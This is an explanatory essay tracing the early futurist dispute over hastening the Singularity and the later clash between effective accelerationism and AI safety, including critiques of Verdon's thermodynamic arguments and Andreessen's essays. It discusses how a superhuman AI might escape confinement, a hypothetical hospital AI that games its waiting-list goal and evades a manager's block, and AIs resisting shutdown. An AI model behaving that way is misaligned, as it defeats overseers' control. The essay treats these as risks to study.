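# Effective accelerationism versus AI safety, and the older dispute over hastening the Singularity

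## What was the early dispute over hastening the Singularity?

The Singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which change may outrun human prediction or control. In the 1990s and 2000s, a small circle of futurists, many of whom knew each other from email lists, argued over whether to bring it about as fast as possible or first learn how to make it safe. Nearly all of them wanted it to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of caution, began on the side of speed. A similar argument reached a mass audience after 2022. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for developing AI and technology as fast as possible with little central control, disagreed with the AI safety community, the researchers, organisations and writers who treat loss of control over advanced AI as a serious risk.

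### Vinge's essay and the Extropians

The futurists took the idea largely from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers that "wake up", from large networks and their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the human intellect. In each case, the new minds would then drive progress, including the design of still better minds, on ever shorter time scales. The statistician I. J. Good had described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge thought Good had captured the core of the idea, but complained that he had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

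Vinge thought governments could not prevent the Singularity even if all of them feared it, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also thought people could not keep a superhuman mind confined. A person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would, he argued, find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. Rules strict enough to bind such a mind would also make it less able than a rival without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He considered human extinction one possible result. He thought people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions, like someone starting an avalanche, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

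Much of the early debate took place on the email list of the Extropians, a libertarian-leaning movement within transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to surpass human biological limits). The Extropians distrusted state control of technology on principle, so from the start few people on the list supported laws against dangerous inventions.

### The case for haste

In *Sites*, a message to the Extropians on 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity". It dwelt on how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be and offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

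Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, later reconstructed the argument behind the word "interim". It starts from the premise that nobody knows whether life has meaning. If life has none, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility drops out of an expected-utility calculation (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability), and one may act as if life has meaning. But philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to say what the meaning is, which suggests that the problem is too hard for humans and that somebody should build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, to solve it. Anyone who objects that it might wipe out humanity must think either that doing so is right or that nothing is right, in which case there is no reason to hold back.

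The mistake is in the last step, which depends on the assumption that any mind clever enough to work out what is right will then do it, and that whatever compels an arbitrary mind to act is what humans mean by "right". Yudkowsky later remarked that he had never noticed he was assuming this when he was younger. Without the assumption, "it would kill everyone" is a prediction about a machine, which a person can make without any view on the meaning of life.

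In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians that he still expected superintelligent beings to be ethical, but was no longer sure that ethics would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". He wanted to go ahead regardless. He argued that every earlier generation had died, that humanity would certainly die within a billion years, and that some generation would eventually face a choice between Singularity and extinction, so he saw no reason to delay. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked. He added that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by the probabilities of the various outcomes, including the dark ones, anywhere between 0% and 90%. A commitment that holds steady across that range rests on a view of value rather than an estimate of risk. In this view, human survival is welcome but not necessary for a good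 outcome.

Two years later, Yudkowsky turned this attitude into a set of principles. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" and Yudkowsky narrowed its meaning. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000; revised 2001) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". People who only believed the Singularity would happen did not qualify, nor did those who wanted a private Singularity that gave godhood to the first to arrive and nothing to the rest. A Singularitarian had to be willing to share whatever fate befell most of humanity.

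The *Principles* also gave reasons for speed that do not depend on the meaning of life. Yudkowsky's main reason was that "someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence" sooner or later, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. The superweapon was nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which he expected to lead to a short, planetwide war. He also argued that people would die during any delay. He put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, about 55 million a year, and he wanted his four grandparents, all still alive, to stay that way. Finally, he thought that any coercion strong enough to cause a real delay would drive the work into secret, probably to rogue states or terrorists. He opposed banning even nanotechnology, the invention he feared most, because he thought a ban would move the danger elsewhere and make a ban on AI more likely.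 He also kept his view from 1998, writing that even a Singularity certain to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share".

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed humans. He described these dates as a deadline for succeeding before nanotechnology arrived, rather than a forecast. He wrote that Singularitarians should resist attempts to regulate AI, evade the rules if resistance failed, and move the project to Australia or China if necessary.

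### Friendliness first

The risk of extinction at first gave Yudkowsky another reason to hasten AI. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled growing up with the belief that scientists and engineers were the good side, who had raised living standards, and that the bad side opposed vaccines, anaesthetics and steam engines. Anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits sounded to him like the bad side. A debate in 1997 or 1998 over whether defence against nanotechnology would be easy first unsettled this view. When some of his allies talked of unassailable walls of diamond, he pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that all intelligent life from Earth might perish. He concluded that AI had to come even sooner, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

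In July 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The following June, it published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the first long treatment of what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits humans without harming them and continues to do so however far it improves beyond the human level. Researchers now speak of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend. Yudkowsky classed unfriendly AI as an existential risk, one that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under one of his proposed safeguards, a self-improving system that went through more than 50,000 improvements with no programmer watching would stop pursuing growth and call for its programmers. Past 51,000, it would go into stasis until they came.

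Yudkowsky still argued against delay, because refusing one risk can mean running into a larger one. For example, people may prefer a 95% chance of taking a 90% risk, with a 5% chance of avoiding risk altogether, to the certainty of taking a 20% risk. The first option carries an 85.5% chance of disaster. He also argued that rising computing power makes AI easier to build every year but doesn't make it easier to make AI Friendly, so waiting would leave the work to less careful people. He thought regulators would probably enforce unworkable rules, and that "relinquishment", the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up certain technologies altogether, assumed a unity that humanity did not have. He concluded that the remaining policy was to choose a favoured technology and accelerate it, and the Institute had accordingly started its own AI project. He expected Friendliness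 to barely slow the project, since that part would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the real break with his earlier views to late 2002. He saw what his 1997 AI proposals would have done if anyone had carried them out, and decided that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". Until then he had treated the Future as something that could not be lost, and had compared his project with rival projects. Now he thought that comparison irrelevant, because even the best available project could kill everyone. He resolved, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

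In the same post, Yudkowsky said he still intended to create artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human intelligence), but could not do so yet because he lacked some piece of knowledge, which he was trying to find. Caution in this period meant solving Friendliness before writing the code, not asking governments to stop everybody else.

That left a gap, which Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, pointed out in the comments below *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Legg wrote that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving Friendliness before building would not be first, and its work was unlikely to affect the future. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete design to study. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a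 separate part to add: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing the destination was good. Both replies are sound advice for a single project, but they don't address the other projects, and on that point Legg had the stronger argument. If careless builders are going to finish first, careful ones can either outrun them or get someone to stop them, and Yudkowsky had by then given up on the first option and argued at length against the second.

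Texts from 1998 to 2001 support the general course of Yudkowsky's conversion story, but the sudden stop in 2002 relies on his own later account. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he warned that he was unsure in what order the events happened, "let alone what year". A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that he had made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, which would suggest that he changed his conclusion more than his way of thinking.

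### The arithmetic of delay

Yudkowsky's change of mind concerned what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. It left open how much would be lost by waiting, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to estimate in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He at first seems to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷, it could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay therefore forgoes about 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom gives this as about 10²⁹ lives per second (dividing by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but the difference doesn't affect the argument). With only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion potential lives per second.

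It looks like an overwhelming case for haste, until one compares the cost of arriving late with that of never arriving. Say that a good future would last *T* years and be equally valuable in each of them, and that humanity has a probability *p* of reaching it. Its expected value is then proportional to *p* × *T*. Suppose that a delay of *d* years raises the probability by one percentage point. The delay pays for itself as long as

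(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) > *p* × *T*, that is, *d* < 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

If *T* is a billion years and success is nearly certain after the delay, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and the longest worthwhile delay is 1% of *T*, or 10 million years. If *p* is one half, it is almost 20 million. Bostrom does not write out these steps, but they support his claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth "over 10 million years" of delay. He observes that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people can realistically cause lasts years or decades. He advises utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, to minimise existential risk without worrying about speed.

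The result depends on the moral premise that people who might one day exist count as much as people alive now. It also assumes that the value of lives adds up and doesn't shrink much with distance in time, and that delay actually lowers the risk. (In 2001, Yudkowsky thought delay would raise it.) Bostrom acknowledged the moral premise. On a "person-affecting" view, which mainly counts people who exist or will exist anyway, sudden extinction takes perhaps 40 years from each living person, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If those people also have some chance of living to enjoy the benefits of very advanced technology, speed matters a great deal, because they may die of old age first. The mention of grandparents in the *Principles* reflects this view.

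More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out the case in which only existing people count. He assumes they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, supposing that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Compared with never launching, launching at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. When the model allows safety work to reduce the danger in the meantime, it is often better to wait, usually for a few years at most. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work is part of the foundation of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily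 in what we do now. Whether to tolerate a delay of ten million years or a 97% chance of annihilation depends mostly on whether future people are counted along with existing ones.

### Those who stayed near the side of haste

Max More, the philosopher who founded the Extropian movement, proposed a Proactionary Principle in 2004 as an answer to the precautionary principle. It required anyone who wanted to restrict a technology to count the benefits lost as well as the harms avoided, and to judge risks by evidence instead of popular fear. The rule concerned the burden of proof and still allowed safeguards. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, went much further. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted a conflict between "Terrans", who would forbid godlike machines, and "Cosmists", who would build them even at the risk of human extinction. The Cosmists' position is close to one that Yudkowsky had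 presented to the Extropians in 1998 and later abandoned.

The most careful objection came from Ben Goertzel, who had worked with the Institute. It had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute. His *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) disputed the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel could find no clear argument for this belief in print, so he assembled one in four steps: (1) a mind picked at random from all possible minds is unlikely to care about humans; (2) human values are so complex and fragile that a rough copy of them will go wrong; (3) an AGI at a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, in a "hard takeoff"; and (4) a hard takeoff from a design without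 proven Friendliness will probably produce something with no respect for human life.

Goertzel thought the claim about random minds was plausible but doubted the rest. Human values have changed throughout history, and they seemed robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had very obviously shown the intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He did not believe anyone could supply the proof, because physicists revise their laws, "Friendliness" is too vague for mathematics, and a general intelligence on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and then decide whether to go on or pause. He also argued that AGI might save people who were dying in the meantime. When a commenter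 compared work on unproven AGI to the Holocaust, Goertzel retorted that if you avoid creating beneficial AGI over speculative worries, "then you're killing my grandma".

He was right that a frightening possibility is not necessarily likely. But he said he had no strong sense of the odds either, and his programme is safe only if the early machines show warning signs before they become dangerous, which the Institute doubted.

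The cautious side was still tiny. In the same year, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. By January 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) was describing the Institute as "a non-profit research institute studying AGI safety", a description that did not mention building AGI. The Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the subject to a wider public, and university groups and AI companies took up alignment research. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, also adopted the cause. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, became one of the field's largest funders. By 2022 AI safety was a profession,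 and EA money funded much of it.

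## What does effective accelerationism claim, and does its argument hold?

Effective accelerationism began as a reaction against that profession. In May 2022, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement, and he and three other pseudonymous authors (bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle) published its first newsletter post. The name plays on "effective altruism". Nadia Asparouhova reported in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis) that Jezos later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". In July, Jezos and bayeslord published a more serious statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

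In December 2023, Forbes used voice analysis to identify Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. Fortune (2023) described him as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. He had since founded Extropic, a company that designs AI chips that use random physical fluctuations, so he has a commercial interest in some of what he predicts.

Verdon described the origins in July 2026 on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He said he had wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status, and that every AI lab he met in the Bay Area shared the same worries about safety. Because Twitter rewarded extremes, he said, he picked the position furthest from the prevailing view and played a character who held it. In a conversation with the musician Grimes, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), he gave another motive, saying he thought fear of AI was making people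 depressed, even suicidal. Because he was playing a character on Twitter, the *Notes* and the long interviews are better guides to his views than his tweets.

### The argument from physics

Verdon and bayeslord start with the origin of life. They cite the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by a steady external source of energy, such as sunlight, can rearrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate more of that energy. He called this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).

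They apply this principle to the rest of history. In their account, living things replicate because a larger number of them consumes free energy faster, and intelligence helps them find patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to the useful ones. They credit this last idea to the philosopher Nick Land, who described markets and technology as a single self-reinforcing process, often called techno-capital. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up the whole process.

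England's work rests on a theorem that the physicist Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. Take a system in contact with surroundings at temperature *T*, and follow it along one path from a starting state to another. If it releases heat *Q* on the way, then

*P*(path) / *P*(reversed path) = e^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the bottom of the fraction is the chance that the system, starting from the end with any outside forces run backwards, retraces its steps. A path that releases a lot of heat is therefore hard to undo, but it need not be likely. If *Q* is 10*kT*, the ratio is about 22,000. A path with a probability of one in a billion, whose reverse has a probability of one in 22 trillion, satisfies the equation perfectly.

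To compare two exact end states, A and B, that a system could reach from the same start, one adds up the paths to each. This gives

*P*(A) / *P*(B) = [*R*(A) / *R*(B)] × [*D*(A) / *D*(B)].

Here *R*(A) is the chance of getting back to the start from A, again with the outside forces reversed, and *D*(A) is 1 divided by the average of e^(−*Q*/*kT*) over the paths that lead to A. *D* tends to be larger when those paths release more heat. If *R* is the same for both states, the state that the system reaches through more dissipation can be exponentially more likely, as Verdon and bayeslord need. But *R* usually differs between the states, and the difference can cancel the advantage. A state behind a high barrier is hard to reach however much heat the paths to it would release. Another problem is that *Q* measures the heat released on the way to A, which doesn't directly show how much energy A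 will capture once it exists.

England also found a minimum cost for replication. If something copies itself at rate *g* and the copies turn back into their ingredients at rate *d*, then

*q*/*kT* + *s* ≥ ln(*g*/*d*),

where *q* is the heat released per copy and *s* is the change in internal entropy, in units of *k*. So a fast and durable replicator must pay at least a certain price in heat and entropy. It doesn't follow that paying more makes it copy itself faster, any more than a minimum fare makes an expensive taxi quick.

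England's work may well help to explain how lifelike structures arise, but it does not show that the universe prefers civilisations, and these formulas give intelligence no special role. The *Notes* move from the first idea to the second partly by changing a word, beginning with matter that turns free energy into "entropy" and ending with civilisation that turns it into "utility". A litre of petrol can do the same amount of work in an ambulance as in a getaway car, and thermodynamics has no quantity for how much that work is worth to anyone. Giulio Prisco, a sympathetic reader, accepted the "will of the universe" in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), but even he thought that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics.

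By 2026, Verdon was also drawing on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and told Manifold that he was preparing work with people from Friston's lab. But the two men use "free energy" to mean different things. In Friston's theory of the brain, it is a statistical quantity, an upper limit on how surprising an organism's sensations are, and organisms are supposed to keep it low. The free energy that Verdon wants civilisation to capture is fuel. The two concepts have mathematical parallels, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

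### What selection increases

Verdon and bayeslord also make a second scientific argument, which favors competition over central planning. They cite the fundamental theorem of natural selection, by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, which relates the rise in a population's average fitness to the variance in fitness, so a more varied population adapts faster.

Suppose a population has two equal groups, one that replaces itself each generation (a growth factor of 1.0) and one that grows by 20% (1.2). The mean growth factor is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. After one generation, the groups are in the ratio 1.0 to 1.2, so the new mean is (1.0² + 1.2²) / 2.2, or about 1.109. The mean has risen by about 0.009, which is the variance divided by the old mean (0.01/1.1). If both groups had a growth factor of 1.1, the mean would have stayed the same.

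So far, this supports e/acc. After ten generations, the faster group makes up 86% of the population and the mean reaches 1.17. But the mean then levels off at 1.2, because selection uses up the variance that drives the increase. A market can lose its variety in the same way when one firm buys or bankrupts the others. New variety then has to come from something else, such as mutation, invention or a government that breaks up monopolies, though the last of these is awkward for the argument in the *Notes*.

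A bigger problem is that fitness means success at leaving copies, so it can rise while well-being falls. If every member of the slow group has a well-being of 10 and every member of the fast group has a well-being of 2, average well-being starts at 6, falls to 5.6 after one generation and reaches 3.1 after ten, while average fitness rises the whole time. If the numbers were swapped, well-being would rise too. Fisher's theorem is compatible with both outcomes. A reader who commented on one of Verdon's debates used the word "cancer" for an entity that puts growth above all else.

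One assumption in the *Notes* would soften this. Verdon and bayeslord write that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, capable machines with no inner experience, because conscious minds will have an evolutionary advantage. If they are right, a future shaped by competition would at least include beings able to enjoy it. But they offer no evidence, and the fact that evolution produced conscious animals doesn't show that engineers will have to make machines conscious to make them capable. Even conscious machines might not be happy or care about humans.

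### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the physics were right, Verdon and bayeslord would still need a premise that physics cannot supply, that people ought to help along whatever the universe makes likely. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that facts alone don't yield a conclusion about what anyone should do. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated it with a story about a doctor who could treat a middle-aged woman's cancer but declines, because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The doctor then explains nitrogen mineralisation at length, and his chemistry may be excellent, but it gives her family no reason to agree with his decision.

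Verdon usually answers that resistance is futile. He said on Manifold that one must "accelerate or die", because whatever stands still loses to whatever adapts, and that "You don't actually have the power to stop progress". But in the same interview he describes a world government that does stop progress, leaving humanity stagnant until an asteroid wipes it out. If people can't stop progress, they don't need to accelerate it, and if they can, the physics doesn't determine whether they should.

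His more interesting answer is that pleasure and pain are a "biased and noisy estimator" of how likely an organism is to persist. Pain signals a risk of death, and heartbreak a risk of fewer descendants. He would rather maximise persistence itself, which he says physicists can measure through the free energy a civilisation captures. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, and he thinks maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and addictive video feeds.

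This may correctly explain why animals evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't show that pain matters only as a warning. Parents love their children because evolution favoured ancestors who did, but a parent who learns this has no reason to start valuing gene frequencies instead. Nor is something good just because we can measure it. We can measure mass, for example, but that gives us no reason to maximise it.

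Verdon doesn't consistently hold the view himself. He opposes a regime of AI controllers because it would cause "a lot of suffering", and says of a totalitarian future, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen". Both are ordinary human reasons, and in the second he values freedom above persistence.

It is also unclear *what* should persist. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and predict that intelligence will move into machines in order to spread to the stars. In 1998, Yudkowsky had been willing to accept humanity's replacement. On Manifold, Verdon expected gene-edited humans, people merged with machines and wholly synthetic minds to coexist, and he wanted people to work out how to fit human culture to the persistence of machines as well as the reverse. He acknowledged a trade-off, since a lineage that never changes dies out while one that changes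 quickly loses its connection with what it was. How much of humanity to keep is therefore a question about values, which measuring captured energy can't settle.

Yudkowsky remarked in December 2023 that he and Verdon seemed to disagree mainly about whether the outcomes were good, and not much about which actions would lead to them. That is a little unfair to the founders' stated position. Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that Verdon and bayeslord both said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord called valuable "reliability engineering". But the thermodynamic argument, in which humans are one arrangement of matter among many, gives no reason to care about human welfare.

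Even someone who accepts Verdon's measure has no clear reason to hurry. Over a billion years, a century's delay would use up one ten-millionth of the available time. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the delay would be worth it for a tiny increase in the chance that a civilisation of any kind, human or machine, survives to use the rest. So the cosmic argument supports caution about anything that might leave no civilisation at all. It supports speed only if delay raises that danger, or if a machine that exterminated humanity and kept growing would count as success.

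### The case against central control

Little of this weakens the political half of e/acc, which does not depend on England's or Fisher's work. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord argue that officials rely on crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe. They add that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that anyone who corrupts the top corrupts everything below it. They also argue that officials like to suppress variety because a uniform society is easier to manage, but that such a society adapts badly when conditions change. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about dispersed knowledge in 1945, and the record of planned economies supports it.

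Verdon also argues that controlling AI would concentrate power. On Manifold, he said the greatest danger was a large gap in AI capability, because a company or country far ahead of the rest could predict and dominate them. He thinks controls would create that gap. Hsu worked through the steps with him. A single country that kept building would win, so controls would have to be worldwide. A world authority would then have to decide who builds what, and the people who ran it could rule everyone else. Verdon thought such an authority would attract the people least fit to run it, even if its founders meant well. He wants open-source models, rival labs and something like a right to bear arms for computing power.

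The fear of a small group with unmatched AI is reasonable, and plenty of safety researchers share it. The trouble is in how far the argument reaches. Running an economy takes an enormous amount of local knowledge, whereas forbidding a few specific acts takes much less. And the claim that a lone holdout would "win" assumes that the holdout can control what it builds, which is the point in dispute. Control also need not reach "every person in a basement", as Verdon put it, while the most capable systems need large data centres. (Extropic's hoped-for chips, with 10,000 times more intelligence per watt by his estimate, would make this reply weaker.)

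Verdon defended his position in a three-hour debate with Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture. MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), released on 3 February, opened with whether society should ban any technology. It discussed leaded petrol and a hypothetical method of triggering "false vacuum collapse", an event that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. These cases are well chosen, because leaded petrol spread its harm so thinly over so many people that companies kept selling it for decades until governments stopped them, and nobody would survive a vacuum collapse to learn from the failed experiment.

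Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on the safety side, analyzed the debate at length in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* (2024). He found Verdon's and Leahy's views of the world remarkably similar, and thought Verdon had asked some excellent questions, many of which lacked good answers. He complained that Verdon kept making a modest claim and then switching to a much stronger one. Verdon briefly conceded that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake, which gives up most of the cosmic argument. After the debate, Verdon accused Leahy of calling for violence. Mowshowitz rejected this because Leahy had been saying that a society needs limits on competition, which the state ultimately enforces.

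The main remaining disagreement is about variance. On Manifold, Hsu told Verdon that people on the safety side would accept as much variety as they could get, provided the risk of something going terribly wrong for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because breakthroughs also come from the extremes, and a society that cuts off one tail of the distribution loses the other. He compared cautious people to savers who keep their money out of the stock market and never get rich.

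Restrictions that prevent harm sometimes prevent benefits too. A rule that makes every new drug take twenty years to approve prevents cures as well as poisonings, though laboratories that keep dangerous viruses behind airlocks still make discoveries about them. Investors and species can survive variance because the failures are separate, so one company can go bankrupt while the others keep trading. But if twenty AI projects each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster that nobody survives, the chance of at least one such disaster would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and every further project would add to it.

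Verdon's best reply is that many AIs of similar strength would restrain each other, and that the way to counter a harmful AI is to build a better one that strengthens the systems the harmful one attacks. This might work where defence can keep up with attack, but it is much less reassuring about an engineered pandemic or AIs that find it easier to cooperate with each other than with their owners.

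### Verdon's position in 2026

In the Manifold interview, held in Berkeley at a conference full of people worried about AI, Verdon presented himself as looking for a synthesis. Much of what he said was familiar, but he put new emphasis on "hyperstition", beliefs that come true because people hold them. He argued that people who obsess over AI catastrophe make it more likely, just as researchers who study dangerous viruses may create and leak one. He thought that warnings about human-level AI had given the heads of AI labs the idea for their product.

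There is some truth in this, since Yudkowsky's circle did help to interest people in building AGI. But Verdon says that catastrophe becomes much less likely if people stop thinking about it. Aircraft designers make crashes less likely by thinking about how they could happen. He also said that current AI systems have little or no interest in their own persistence. A system could resist being switched off without such an interest, since almost any unfinished task would give it a reason to.

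The interviewers asked whether he would prefer China to continue or pause if the United States paused frontier AI development. He didn't choose, and said China would secretly break any deal between the two countries because there was too much to gain, an argument similar to the one Vinge made about bans in 1993. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, saying that they are purely destructive while intelligence creates order.

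On regulation, though, he said that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thought "a balance is important". Since "so few bits of information can flow to the top", he wanted only a few bits of control to come back down, citing the Federal Reserve, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies. He allowed that "maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but thought every current proposal had the wrong scope and that for now "no regulation is best". A requirement to test the largest models before release, with everything else left alone, would seem to fit his preference for limited central control.

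## What did Marc Andreessen argue in 2023, and how was he answered?

Marc Andreessen brought accelerationism to a much larger audience and left out most of the physics. He had co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and later Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. At the end of May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen published an essay against such fears on 6 June and a broader manifesto on 16 October.

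### Intelligence, Baptists and bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that smarter people do better at almost everything social scientists measure, from health and income to resolving conflicts, and that without intelligence we would all still be living in mud huts. He predicted that AI would augment everyone's intelligence. Every child would have an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist would have a collaborator, and generals would have advisers who helped them avoid needless bloodshed. He concluded that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation.

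The literary critic Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's text, complained that this account includes no failures. He argued that people also used their intelligence to build weapons, and that leaders who start wars often intend the bloodshed, so better advice might only help them kill more efficiently.

Andreessen explained the widespread fear of AI with a model that economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers made fortunes because the ban closed down their legal competitors. In his account, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that would protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the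 American banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew much bigger.

Large companies do sometimes capture their regulators, and it is sensible to ask who would gain from a proposed AI law. But Andreessen went further, calling AI safety an apocalypse cult and writing that anyone who draws a salary or a grant for spreading fear of AI is probably a "bootlegger" too, his term for someone who stands to profit from regulation. A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true, just as fire is a real danger even though people who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of it.

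Andreessen himself stands to gain from light regulation, because his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME. Self-interest also doesn't explain everyone on the other side. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Excluding everyone with an interest from the debate would exclude nearly everyone who understands AI.

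### Whether AI has to be alive to be dangerous

Andreessen listed five fears about AI, and the first was that it will kill everyone. He called this a "category error". He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He wrote that AI "doesn't want" anything because it's not alive, and that it's no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

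The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He agreed with much of what Andreessen wrote about regulation and China, but objected that Andreessen never engaged with misalignment. Patel argued that building and owning something doesn't guarantee control of it, since the people who built the Chernobyl power station did not want a meltdown. *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also warned against moving from "AI won't have intentions" to "there is nothing to worry about".

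A guided missile shows why the step fails. It isn't alive, but it changes course when its target does, and it will follow the wrong ship just as well if someone has locked it onto that one. "Goal" here describes what the machine does and doesn't imply that the machine feels anything.

Modern AI adds a further difficulty, because programmers don't write its behaviour line by line. They choose a measure of success, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well. Suppose a hospital trains a system to shorten its waiting list. Treating patients faster would do that, but so would deleting their names. If a manager blocks the deletions, a system that is good at planning may find another way to delete names, or a way to stop the manager noticing. It could do this without fearing death or resenting the manager, because its training rewarded shorter lists and the block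 is an obstacle to them.

That makes the danger possible, but not necessarily likely. Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis people worried about AI had and what would falsify it, and said he mostly heard "You can't prove it won't happen!" It was a fair question. Nobody can test extinction itself, but people can test some of the steps that might lead to it, such as whether capable systems work around restrictions that get in the way of a task.

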